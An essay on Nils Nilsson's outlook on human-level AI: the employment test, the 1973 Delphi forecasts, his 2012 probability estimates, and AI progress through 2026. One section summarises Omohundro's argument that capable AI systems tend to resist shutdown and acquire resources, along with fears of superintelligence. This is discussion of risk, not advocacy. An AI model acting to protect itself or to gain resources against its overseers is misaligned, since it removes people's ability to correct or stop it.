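# Nils Nilsson's outlook on human-level AI in The Quest for Artificial Intelligence

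## Nilsson, his book and the earlier forecasts he reviewed (1957 to 2009)

Nils Nilsson was a Stanford computer scientist and one of the early researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Late in his career he wrote a history of the field, ending with a chapter on how earlier predictions had fared and whether anyone would ever build a machine as intelligent as a person. He thought someone would, probably within this century.

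*Routes to the Summit*, a talk abstract from about 2006, includes a short account of Nilsson's career. He took a doctorate in electrical engineering at Stanford in 1958, then spent twenty-three years at SRI International, a research institute in California. There he co-invented A*, an algorithm that finds the shortest route through a network. At each step, A* extends the partial route with the lowest total of length so far plus estimated length remaining. He also co-invented STRIPS, a planning system. A programmer specifies what each action requires and what it changes, and STRIPS searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. He directed the work on Shakey, a wheeled robot that combined perception, planning and movement. In 1985 he returned to Stanford to chair the computer science department, which he did until 1990.

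Cambridge University Press published *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* in October 2009, with a 2010 copyright date. In it, Nilsson (2010) traced the history of AI from Aristotle's musings about tools that work by themselves to the laboratories of his own day. His outlook is in the last chapter, chapter 35, "The Quest Continues". He began that chapter with old forecasts, then surveyed the research of the time, and turned to human-level AI in section 35.2.

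### Human-level AI and the employment test

Nilsson used "human-level AI" to mean machines that can do most of what people do using intelligence. He said that achieving it requires, at a minimum, knowing how to build machines that can do the work people now get paid for. This standard depends on what engineers can build, so a job can count as one that machines can do even if employers keep hiring people for it because of price, law or habit.

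Nilsson had been urging his colleagues to pursue this goal since 1995, when he published "Eye on the Prize". He thought AI researchers had drifted away from it. He wrote that during the 1970s the field moved from general problem solvers to expert programs, partly because general systems were "very hard" to build (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a review of the history of AI forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy). Nilsson wanted more work on what he called habile systems, general systems that could learn to use specialized tools as people do. For instance, a habile system could learn to use a tax program instead of having one built in.

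A year later he posed the challenge of building a robot to run errands in an ordinary office building. It would have to perform any task that people there might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and arms, and work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming.

Nilsson proposed the employment test in a 2005 *AI Magazine* article titled "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" To pass, programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do. Progress toward passing is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson had every kind of paid work in mind, from unskilled labor to management. For an April 2008 lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), he took examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. His slide included roofer's helper, paralegal, marriage and family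 counselor, dishwasher, geographer and computer programmer, and he asked whether machines could do these jobs.

He offered this as a replacement for the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge, conversing in text, cannot reliably tell it from a person. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, had argued in 1995 against using the Turing test to measure progress in AI, and Nilsson cited them in chapter 35. The employment test can show progress year by year as machines become able to do a larger fraction of jobs, whereas the Turing test is pass or fail, and a fail doesn't show how far the machine still has to go. The employment test also measures useful work rather than the ability to pass as human, so a machine that repaired small engines well (another job on the slide) would count even if it could not hold a conversation.

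The test is imprecise, though. If every job title on the list counts equally, automating the work of geographers raises the score as much as automating that of retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. Weighting the jobs by workers, hours or wages would give different fractions. The judge must also decide what "acceptably" means, and employers, customers and co-workers may disagree.

The test also doesn't require general-purpose systems, which were what Nilsson most wanted. A collection of 1,500 separate programs, each built for one job, would get a perfect score. In his 2005 article, Nilsson explicitly rejected this approach. He argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that would start with a modest but still extensive set of built-in abilities and that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs. The best reason for this is in his office-robot challenge. He did not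 think the builders could anticipate every task the occupants would come up with, so the robot would have to learn some of them on the job.

Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted Nilsson's 2005 formulation in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which drew on a workshop held in October 2009, the month his book appeared. The twelve researchers doubted that anyone could yet devise a fine-grained measure of general intelligence, and the formulation was the best high-level goal they could agree on. Their example of what to avoid was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, because moving it to call-center support would have taken significant reprogramming. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

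### Simon's chess champion

The first forecast in chapter 35 is Herbert Simon's famous 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the prediction, which Nilsson called "markedly overoptimistic".

Simon's chess milestone came thirty years late, and it was also a much weaker sign of general intelligence than people had expected in 1957. Muehlhauser, citing an early history of the field, reports that AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed they would have the core of human thought if they got to the essence of great chess playing. Deep Blue became a champion without that core. Adams and colleagues point out that it could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial human reprogramming.

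In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article on Nilsson's robot, Shakey, in which AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser collects other complaints about the article, including that the reporter described Shakey hurrying from office to office when the team had never demonstrated the robot for him. According to one historian, Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor. So at least some of the hype of those years came from the press, and it would be unfair to blame the researchers for all of it.

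### The 1973 Delphi study

The other forecast is more informative because it covers several products and comes from a panel. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and two colleagues asked AI experts when various intelligent machines would exist as prototypes and as commercial products. Nilsson called the four researchers SRI engineers, but only two of them worked at SRI. Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler were at Lockheed's research laboratory in Palo Alto.

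They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see the group's medians and ranges, and revise their answers until they settle. The four described the exercise in *IEEE Spectrum* (1974). They listed 21 hypothetical products, tested a draft questionnaire on AI researchers and Delphi specialists, and revised it. Forty-one AI experts then completed three rounds, which took each person about five hours in total. Answers were anonymous so nobody had to defend a guess in front of colleagues.

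The organizers acknowledged that some experts disliked the approach and answered half-heartedly. They also reported that participants' ratings of their own expertise clustered around "moderately expert", because experts tended to be modest and novices did not. They tried to correct for this but did not think there was a valid way to do so.

Nilsson reprinted the final medians for five of the products:

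| Product | Median prototype date | Median commercial date |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic medical diagnostician | 1976 | 1980 |
| Robot servant for all household tasks | 2000 | 2010 |
| Voice-operated typewriter | 1985 | 1992 |
| Automatic high-quality translator of text | 1987 | 1995 |
| Robot chauffeur for city streets and country highways | 1992 | 2000 |

The table's date of 1976 for the prototype diagnostician is uncertain, because the same four people put it at about 1980 in IEEE Spectrum. The system described there takes data directly from patients, which may make it harder to build than the one in the table.

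Not all experts of the time were optimistic about general intelligence. The abstract of the 1973 paper describes machines as "still remote" from anything comparable to human thought. The paper also reprinted a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% of them expected adult human-level computing systems within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (after 2022). Nilsson left this poll out of the chapter. Including it would have made the period's forecasts look much more cautious than Simon's prediction suggests.

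### The verdict of 2009

In 2009, Nilsson thought the robot servant and robot chauffeur were still "quite a ways off" and the other three forecasts were "perhaps only somewhat too optimistic".

This seems right for the voice typewriter. The definition in IEEE Spectrum required transcription at the speed of normal speech with no more errors than a human typist. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program for continuous speech, went on sale in 1997, five years after the date the panel had forecast for a commercial product. In 2009 such programs still worked best for one speaker with a good microphone, and mostly could not handle the courtroom and meeting transcription forecast in the magazine. Still, an office worker could buy something close to what the panel had in mind.

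The translator forecast is harder to judge. By 2009 anyone online could use Google Translate for free to get the gist of a foreign-language page, but few readers would have called the results high-quality, and the panel's date for a commercial version had passed fourteen years earlier.

Nilsson was too generous about the automatic diagnostician. The panel had expected a commercial product within seven years. Thirty-six years later, doctors could consult programs that suggested possible diagnoses, and machines helped to read electrocardiograms, but no general automatic diagnostician was on the market. The panel may have expected quick progress because interactive programs that took in symptoms and test results and returned a diagnosis already existed when it met. Relative to the time the panel allowed, this forecast was the furthest off of the five.

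The two robots were as far off as he said, although the panel's date for a commercial servant, 2010, had not quite arrived. The most capable home robots in chapter 35 were research machines. One of them, Stanford's STAIR, could pick up unfamiliar objects 87.8% of the time, which meant lifting the object about a foot and holding it for thirty seconds. Its builders hoped it would one day tidy a room and cook a meal. The Foresight Institute's *AI: How Close Are We?*, an undated essay that mentions robots of about the same period, doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing even a simpler household test, let alone what it called the "Nilsson Test". John McCarthy, another founder of the field, had perhaps been wiser than the panel. Muehlhauser found a 1978 article in which McCarthy put domestic robots anywhere from five to 500 years away.

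The robot chauffeur was further along than the robot servant. A driverless Volkswagen had covered 132 miles of desert in 2005, and in 2007 six driverless cars finished a course of mock city streets, with other traffic, on a former air base in California. If those cars count as prototypes, they came about fifteen years after the date the panel had forecast, and no driverless car was on sale.

The panel predicted the order of the products better than their dates. It put the typewriter ahead of the translator, the chauffeur after both, and the servant last, which still looked about right in 2009. Nilsson ended his 2008 lecture with a chart that fits this pattern, which he credited to his former SRI colleague Peter Hart. It shows AI's progress as a person growing younger: a 40-year-old diagnostician in 1970, a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and a 10-year-old child at a date marked only with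 question marks. The joke is that the expert's specialized knowledge was easier to program than the abilities every child has, many of which a household servant needs.

In *Routes to the Summit*, Nilsson had only reported that most researchers still pursuing human-level AI thought it might take another fifty years or longer. In chapter 35, he drew a lesson from the forecasts by Simon and the Delphi panel, writing that he hesitated to make any predictions "that do not seem rather obvious". His one exception was the prediction that human-level AI would someday come.

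## What Nilsson predicted, and the dates he added later (2009 to 2012)

Nilsson made only one prediction in chapter 35, that people will someday build machines whose intelligence equals and exceeds that of humans "in all of its manifestations". In section 35.2.3, he declined to say when human-level AI would arrive, except that it would "probably be sometime in this century". He gave no timing more specific than "someday" for machines that exceed people.

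### The argument

Nilsson's case takes up a single sentence. He believed that humans are machines ("for what else could we be?") and that people will eventually build machines that can do whatever humans can do, since they will have economic and scientific reasons to. In steps:

1. Humans are machines, so machines with human-level intelligence are possible.
2. If such machines are possible, people can eventually work out how to build them.
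3. People will keep trying, because success would pay and because they want to understand the brain.
4. So people will someday build them.

Philosophers have mostly attacked step 1. In 1961 John Lucas argued against it from Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true statement that is unprovable within the system. Lucas thought a person could see that the statement was true but a machine could not. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that this argument treats a program on a real computer as a perfect reasoner that instantly knows everything its rules imply. Neither real programs nor people are like that, so it is hard to see why the theorem should separate them.

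David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist whom Nilsson quoted, thought it "hugely unlikely, though not impossible" that anyone would ever make a conscious mind out of software. But he thought an unconscious simulated intelligence was certainly possible, and Nilsson's employment test requires only that. Nilsson expected researchers to build machines that argue convincingly that they are conscious, and said he would have to accept their claim, "just as I assent to yours".

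Step 2 is shakier, because even if the brain is a machine, people may not be able to understand it or match it with computers at a reasonable cost. Many people close to the field doubted it. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) published a poll from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College attended by many prominent AI researchers and a group of graduate students. The poll asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 said never and another 50 said more than fifty years. The wording set a higher bar than doing people's jobs, but 41% still answered "never" to something Nilsson expected to happen someday.

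Nilsson was surely right that employers would like cheaper labor, but his own career shows that this doesn't automatically lead to funding for general intelligence. When he proposed work on general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, potential sponsors would ask exactly what the robot was going to do, and "general purpose" seldom satisfied them. The economic motive is much weaker in the decades before a general system is good enough to sell.

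Even if all four steps are right, they don't show that human-level AI will arrive by 2100. Someone could have made the same argument in 1809, and it wouldn't have helped them guess the century. Estimating a date requires some idea of how far the field still has to go and how fast it is moving, which Nilsson didn't claim to have. He thought there was probably a long way to go, "but we won't know until we get there". "Probably this century" was the judgment of someone who had worked on the problem for about fifty years, and should be weighed as such.

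### Was it the right goal?

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Pat Hayes and Ken Ford objected to human-level AI as a goal, whether or not anyone could reach it. They wrote that the world had plenty of people, and that people already knew how to produce more. They wanted machines that would amplify human thought as hydraulic power amplifies muscle. Computers were useful, they argued, because they were not like people, and they looked forward to owning several "idiot savants" for jobs like mowing the lawn and preparing taxes. Their favorite comparison was with flight, where progress came once inventors stopped copying birds. They also thought human level was in some ways too modest a goal, because programs already beat people at many things.

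Nilsson replied that nobody yet knew how to automate "many, many" human skills, and that researchers would keep trying for the two reasons in his main argument. Employers would want AI systems that cost less than people, however many people there were, and scientists would want working models of the brain.

This is a prediction about what researchers will do, while Hayes and Ford were arguing about what they should do. But it does answer the point about shortages. Employers pay for human work, often a great deal, so it is scarce in the sense that matters to them. Much of the rest of the objection applies to the Turing test and not to Nilsson's test. A machine can do a bookkeeper's job without resembling a bookkeeper, just as an airplane flies without feathers. None of this counters Hayes and Ford's preference for tools that support people over machines that replace them, and Nilsson didn't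 really engage with that preference.

### Superintelligence and its dangers

Nilsson took the idea that machines would surpass human level from other people. The oldest version he quoted is from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good added the condition that the first such machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

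The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a computer superintelligence by 2030 and called it a singularity, a point at which technological progress becomes unimaginably fast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045, based mostly on extrapolating exponential trends in technology. Nilsson reported Vinge's date without comment. He said that some of Kurzweil's predictions "seem rather outlandish" and that the whole idea had met with much derision, but he left readers to judge. He also took no side on a $20,000 bet from 2002, in which the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor wagered that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and Kurzweil wagered that one would.

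In section 35.2.4, Nilsson discussed the dangers and asked whether society would by then have an order that stopped the machines from "fighting us and each other". He quoted the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who in 1987 described the fear that dictators or small oligarchies might rule through robot armies and police, with no need for human cooperation. Schwartz also described the fear that people with no reason left to work or strive would sink into pure pleasure-seeking.

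In those scenarios people cause the trouble, but Nilsson also summarized a 2007 Stanford lecture by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who was worried about the machines themselves. Omohundro argued that a capable system will pursue the goals its designers give it as effectively as it can. Almost any goal is harder to achieve if someone switches the system off, and easier with more money, energy and computing power. So a capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, even if nobody asked it to and its goal sounds harmless. This reminded Nilsson of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Omohundro's remedy was to build in human values from the beginning, including compassion and respect for human rights and property rights.

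Nilsson thought these concerns were valid. He replied that people would first have to agree on what "human values" are, and that this would be tough because disagreements about values often lead to wars.

That is a fair criticism of the remedy, but it doesn't reduce the danger. It also overstates how much agreement the remedy needs. People who disagree about religion and property mostly agree that a machine shouldn't kill everyone, and a machine that reliably respected that one value would remove the worst of the problem. Nilsson didn't discuss whether engineers would know how to give a machine even one value that everybody shared. Armstrong and colleagues later made a different criticism, that Omohundro was too confident. They judged that his argument worked much better as a warning about what general AI systems could do than as a statement of what they would necessarily do.

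Some early readers missed this passage. *Nils Nilsson's AI History*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site where many members worried about AI risk, cited the book's pages on the singularity and complained that Nilsson never explained what "the risk" was. The writer thought there was no mention of "friendliness, even under other names", and asked if anyone had found one. Friendliness was the site's term for an AI having goals that are good for people. Omohundro's proposal to build in human values fits that definition, and it comes only a few pages after the ones the post cited.

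### The dates he gave in 2012

In early 2012 Nilsson gave numerical estimates for human-level AI in reply to Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong contributor who was emailing researchers questions about AI risk and posting their answers. Kruel interviewed 37 experts, according to *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts.

Kruel asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Nilsson objected that intelligence has many components and that machines were already ahead on some of them, such as chess, calculus and scheduling. So he changed the question to one he could answer: when would AI be able to do around 80% of human jobs as well as people do them, or better? His answers, which Bostrom reprinted in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*,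 were:

- 10% chance by 2030
- 50% chance by 2050
- 90% chance by 2100

This milestone differs slightly from the one in the book, which covered all paid work, and the last fifth of jobs could easily be the hardest. But "as well or better" is a higher standard than "acceptably", the word used in the original employment test. If the two changes roughly cancel out, 90% by 2100 is a more confident version of "probably this century". Nilsson warned Kruel that his answers were "maybe hasty!", so it would be a mistake to rely on the exact figures.

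He was still more willing to give dates than the three other researchers whose replies Kruel published alongside his. Hector Levesque, who works on how machines represent knowledge, answered "No idea." David Plaisted said that human-level intelligence always takes longer than people think, and Peter Bentley called the term largely meaningless.

Kruel also asked how likely a human-level system was to improve itself to "massive superhuman intelligence". Nilsson gave 5% for within hours, 50% for within days and 90% for within five years. These numbers are startling because he had kept his distance from the singularity in print. Combined with his dates, they make Kurzweil look much less outlandish. A straight line between Nilsson's points for 2030 and 2050 gives a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. With a 90% chance of the further improvement within five years, that implies at least a 27%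 chance of superhuman AI by 2045, Kurzweil's year. Vinge's date of 2030 looks less plausible, because Nilsson gave only a 10% chance of human-level AI by then, and superhuman AI can't be more likely than that.

### One in 7,700

When Kruel asked about human extinction, Nilsson put the probability that badly done AI would cause it at 0.01% for the current century, adding, "Beyond that, who knows?" Later readers found this answer the hardest to reconcile with his others.

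This risk is low even if superhuman AI arrives by 2100. A straight line between his estimates for 2050 and 2100 gives an 86% chance of human-level AI by 2095. He put the chance that superhuman AI would follow within five years at 90%, so the chance of superhuman AI by 2100 is about 77% (0.86 × 0.9). Human-level AI that arrived after 2095 and improved quickly would add at most four percentage points. If all the extinction risk comes from superhuman AI, the risk once it exists is 0.0001 ÷ 0.77, or about 1 in 7,700.

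Readers on LessWrong objected that Nilsson's answers were hard to reconcile. If superhuman machines are more likely than not to arrive this century, and nobody yet knows how to control them, near-certainty that humanity will survive needs an argument, which Nilsson did not give. One reader defended him by saying that he was thinking about automating production, and that software that fills orders for paperclips does not try to make as many paperclips as possible.

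This defense has some merit, because Nilsson said he was measuring superhuman intelligence by the employment test. A machine can be better than people at their jobs without being able to outwit all of humanity, which is what "massive superhuman intelligence" suggests. But people's jobs include military planning, computer security and AI research. A system that did all of those better than any person would still be dangerous if it had the drives that Omohundro described, and Nilsson had called Omohundro's concerns valid.

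Kruel asked for the probability of extinction *given* badly done AI, which he defined as a general AI able to modify itself and not provably safe. Nilsson's phrase "during the current century" makes his answer sound like an overall probability, and the calculation above is based on that reading. If he was instead answering the question as Kruel wrote it, no division is needed and the risk from even a badly built system is 1 in 10,000, which makes the tension slightly worse.

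Still, he told Kruel that awareness of AI risk was "not as high as it should be", and that spending on making AI safe should start a little above the current level and grow to "vastly" more as general AI got closer. This is consistent with a tiny probability of extinction, because with seven billion people alive in 2012, a 0.01% chance means 700,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. He ranked other dangers higher for this century, including terrorists with nuclear weapons and global warming.

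### How he compared with other experts

Several surveys between 2009 and 2013 used the same three probabilities. The table gives their median answers. The medians for the first three surveys come from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). Müller and Bostrom ran the other four surveys.

| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) conference, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
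| Winter Intelligence conference, Oxford, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 20 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, asked 2012 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| **Nilsson, 2012** | 1 | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |

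Bostrom called Nilsson's distribution "quite representative of many experts", and it was, though at the cautious end. Nilsson's 10% date is later than every median in the table, no group's 50% date is later than his, and only one group has a later 90% date.

The groups answered different questions. The 2009 survey question was about passing the Turing test, and Kruel usually asked about science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Müller and Bostrom, who came closest to Nilsson, asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and later admitted that they should have said what "most" meant. If it meant just over half, Nilsson's 80% was a harder target, which could explain some of his caution.

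Müller and Bostrom's combined median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, ten years before Nilsson's. But 72 of their 170 answers came from participants at the AGI conferences, who wanted the field to return to building general intelligence and were presumably more hopeful about it than most. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050, so Nilsson's date was typical of respondents from outside those conferences.

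Bostrom thought the surveyed experts were too confident that human-level AI would arrive this century. In his view, a 10% chance of not having it by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. His criticism also applies to Nilsson's last date.

Nilsson differed far more from his colleagues on how soon superhuman AI would follow human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom asked how long after human-level AI there would be machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Among the most-cited authors, the medians were 5% and 50%. Nilsson had given a 50% chance within days. His use of the employment test can't explain much of the gap, because the survey also measured superhuman ability by professions.

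He was also much less worried than the respondents, who on average gave an 18% chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", meaning an existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave 8% on average, which is still about 600 times the 1 in 7,700 that Nilsson's answers imply. However, a few very high answers can pull up an average, and the question covered the long run and outcomes other than extinction. Kruel's other interviewees were closer to Nilsson. AI Impacts found that most of them considered extinction implausible, and Pat Hayes, of Hayes and Ford, answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous."

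It was hard to know how much to trust these dates at the time. Armstrong and colleagues examined a large collection of AI forecasts and found no convergence on a date and no visible difference between experts and non-experts. Forecasts may also be biased in either direction. People who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it and attend conferences about it. The organizer of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of online notes on Bostrom's chapter, estimated that this could move a group's median by a few decades. But Nilsson had complained for years that concern for respectability made his colleagues timid, which may have led them to give later dates.

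The economist Robin Hanson tried to avoid this problem by asking roughly ten AI experts how far their subfields had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About half said 5 to 10% of the way, and hardly anyone said progress was speeding up. AI Impacts calculated that at that rate, most subfields would need more than 200 years to reach human level. That would put human-level AI well beyond the year by which Nilsson was 90% sure it would arrive.

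## What became of the machines and methods he wrote about (2009 to 2026)

If progress had continued at the pace Hanson's experts reported, most of AI would still have been far from human level in 2026. Progress sped up instead. Four of the five products in the 1973 study now do useful work every day, but the household robot still falls well short.

### The five products

For diagnosis, the best recent evidence is a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026). *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 60 speech recognition systems. Kocmi and colleagues had professional annotators mark errors in machine translations for *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (2025). Kusano and colleagues, most of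 whom work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). Joanna Stern tried NEO, a $20,000 household robot, for the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2025.

| Product | Recent result | What people still do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnostician | Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening; pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8% | Radiologists read every scan | Gommers and colleagues, 2026 |
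| Voice typewriter | The best system got about 6% of English words wrong on average | Check transcripts where errors matter | Srivastav and colleagues, 2025 |
| Translator | A general language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked at or near the top for most language pairs | Check translations where errors matter | Kocmi and colleagues, 2025 |
| Robot chauffeur | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over the same distance | Remote staff advise cars that get stuck | Kusano and colleagues, 2025 |
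| Robot servant | Took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher | A remote operator controlled it throughout Stern's test | Stern, 2025 |

Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. That was twenty years after the panel's date, but only eleven years after Nilsson wrote that the robot chauffeur seemed quite a ways off. "Automatic" is a fair word for the taxis because the remote staff help them interpret confusing scenes but do not steer them.

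Nilsson had thought the automated diagnostician was nearly on schedule. In a Swedish trial, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the riskiest. Machines do diagnose alone in a few narrow cases. In 2018, for example, US regulators authorized a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

The general diagnostician that the panel had in mind exists as a research system. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues gave a system 304 difficult published cases and let it ask questions and order tests. It reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of them, against 20% for a group of experienced physicians. The comparison favors the system, because the physicians could not look anything up or consult a colleague. Still, the main obstacles now seem to be proving that such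 systems are safe with real patients and deciding who is responsible for their mistakes.

Translation is similar, in that a 2024 US rule requires health providers to have a qualified human review machine translations of critical texts. Speech recognition comes closest to the panel's description, although the best system in Srivastav and colleagues' comparison got about one word in ten wrong on recordings of meetings.

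### Learning by reading

All of the language systems in the table depend on a change in how machines acquire knowledge. Nilsson described three approaches: people could write knowledge by hand as logical sentences, programs could mine it from databases, or programs could read it in ordinary text. Researchers called the last approach learning by reading, and Nilsson's main example was TextRunner, from Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington.

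In the sentence "EBay was originally founded by Pierre Omidyar", TextRunner first found the two noun phrases. A trained classifier then identified which words between them expressed a relation. The program stored the result as a logical relation, (Ebay, Founded-by, Pierre-Omidyar), and treated a relation as more reliable if it appeared on many pages. By the time of the book, TextRunner had run on 500 million web pages. Users could query the relations and see which pages an answer came from.

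Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon took this approach furthest. Its program NELL started reading the web in January 2010 and, over about eight years, collected more than 100 million candidate beliefs, most of them with low confidence.

A large language model learns by guessing the next piece of a text. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, or weights, to make the actual next token more probable. If the tokens are w₁, w₂ and so on, training reduces the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), a penalty that is large whenever the model gave the true token a low probability. A model that has stored who founded eBay gets a smaller penalty on the sentence about Omidyar. Over trillions of tokens, reducing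 this penalty also leads the model to pick up grammar, other facts, styles of argument and some ability to reason.

Language models fulfill the aim of learning by reading. They get their knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone encoding the facts for them, and can answer questions about nearly any subject. But Nilsson expected learning by reading to draw on logical representations, and language models succeeded without them.

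Language models lack some advantages of TextRunner's database, where a relation was easy to inspect, correct and trace to its source. They spread each fact over many weights. They can also fail to reverse a relation, which is trivial in logic. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Newer models often search the web as they answer, which restores the link to a source page.

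### From perception to action

Nilsson was interested in layered models of the cortex, the outer part of the brain. These models built increasingly abstract features from pixels and could recognize an object at different sizes and angles. As far as he knew, people had used them only for perception. He asked whether they could also learn to understand, reason, plan and choose actions, and whether one could control a robot.

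Layered neural networks have since done all of these things, although most of them resemble the cortex only loosely:

- **2012:** Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network cut the error rate in a major image recognition contest to 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Geoffrey Hinton was one of the researchers whose cortical models Nilsson had mentioned.
- **2013–2016:** DeepMind, a London AI company, trained networks to choose actions. One learned Atari games from the pixels and the score. Another, AlphaGo, combined networks with search and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.
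- **2017–2020:** Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that handles long text efficiently. OpenAI used it for GPT-3, which could attempt new tasks from a description and a few examples.
- **2023:** Google DeepMind's RT-2 controlled a robot arm with a network trained on web text and images. It produced the arm's movements as tokens, much as it produced words.
- **2024–2026:** Developers rewarded models for solving problems correctly, which taught them to reason at length before answering. They then built agents, which plan, use software and check their own work over many steps.

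Work that imitated the brain more closely had less effect. Nilsson described a 2007 simulation by Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM, which had 55 million neurons and 448 billion connections, about the scale of a rat's cortex. The team's project produced a chip with a million artificial neurons in 2014. But Modha's next major chip, in 2023, ran the kind of neural networks that were in wide use.

John McCarthy had described a race between simulating how the mind works and writing programs that mimic intelligent behavior. The winning approach, large language models, drew on both. These models use neural networks very loosely modeled on the brain, and they learned most of their behavior by imitating human writing.

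### The child machine

Nilsson thought Marvin Minsky had been "exactly right" in 1961 to recommend teaching a machine through a graded sequence of problems, each solvable with methods learned on the one before. The only alternatives Minsky saw were to give the machine advanced resources at the start or to repeat something like evolution. Alan Turing had similarly suggested in 1950 building a program like a child's mind and then educating it.

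Language models mostly did without a child's gradual education. In the main stage of training, a nursery rhyme and a tax statute may appear side by side. Minsky's advice applies better to the later stages, when developers reward a model for solving problems. The model learns nothing from problems it never solves and little from those it always solves, so developers try to choose ones in between. It can start with fairly hard problems because of what it has already learned from text. That earlier learning is closer to Minsky's "advanced resources" than to a graded education, although people did not have to program it by hand.

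Nilsson also quoted a list of four abilities that the roboticist Rodney Brooks wanted machines to have. Brooks thought higher intelligence in people might have evolved from these abilities.

Machines have the object recognition of a two-year-old for most practical purposes. They can name far more kinds of object in a photograph than a toddler can, although they need many more examples to learn them.

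Machines passed the language ability of a four-year-old long ago, but again they learn less efficiently than children do. According to Warstadt and colleagues' *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), children hear about two to seven million words a year, so a four-year-old has heard at most 28 million. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on over 15 trillion tokens, hundreds of thousands of times as much.

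Machines have most clearly failed to match the dexterity of a six-year-old, who can pick up a new toy and work out how to use it. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHA Unleashed*, taught a pair of robot arms to tie shoelaces and hang shirts, but they needed thousands of human demonstrations for such tasks.

Machines probably have the social understanding of an eight-year-old in text. Fortune (2026) describes how the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested whether language models can track what other people believe. GPT-3 answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. Kosinski's later version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), had stricter controls, and GPT-4 solved 75% of its tasks, about as many as a six-year-old. Models have improved a great deal since then. But a child in a playground has to notice who saw what, which is already stated in a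 written story.

Nilsson called these abilities "important, and perhaps necessary" steps toward human-level AI. Machines were writing software and proving theorems before they could handle objects as well as a six-year-old can, so the abilities turned out not to be necessary for intellectual work, though dexterity still looks necessary for a plumber's job.

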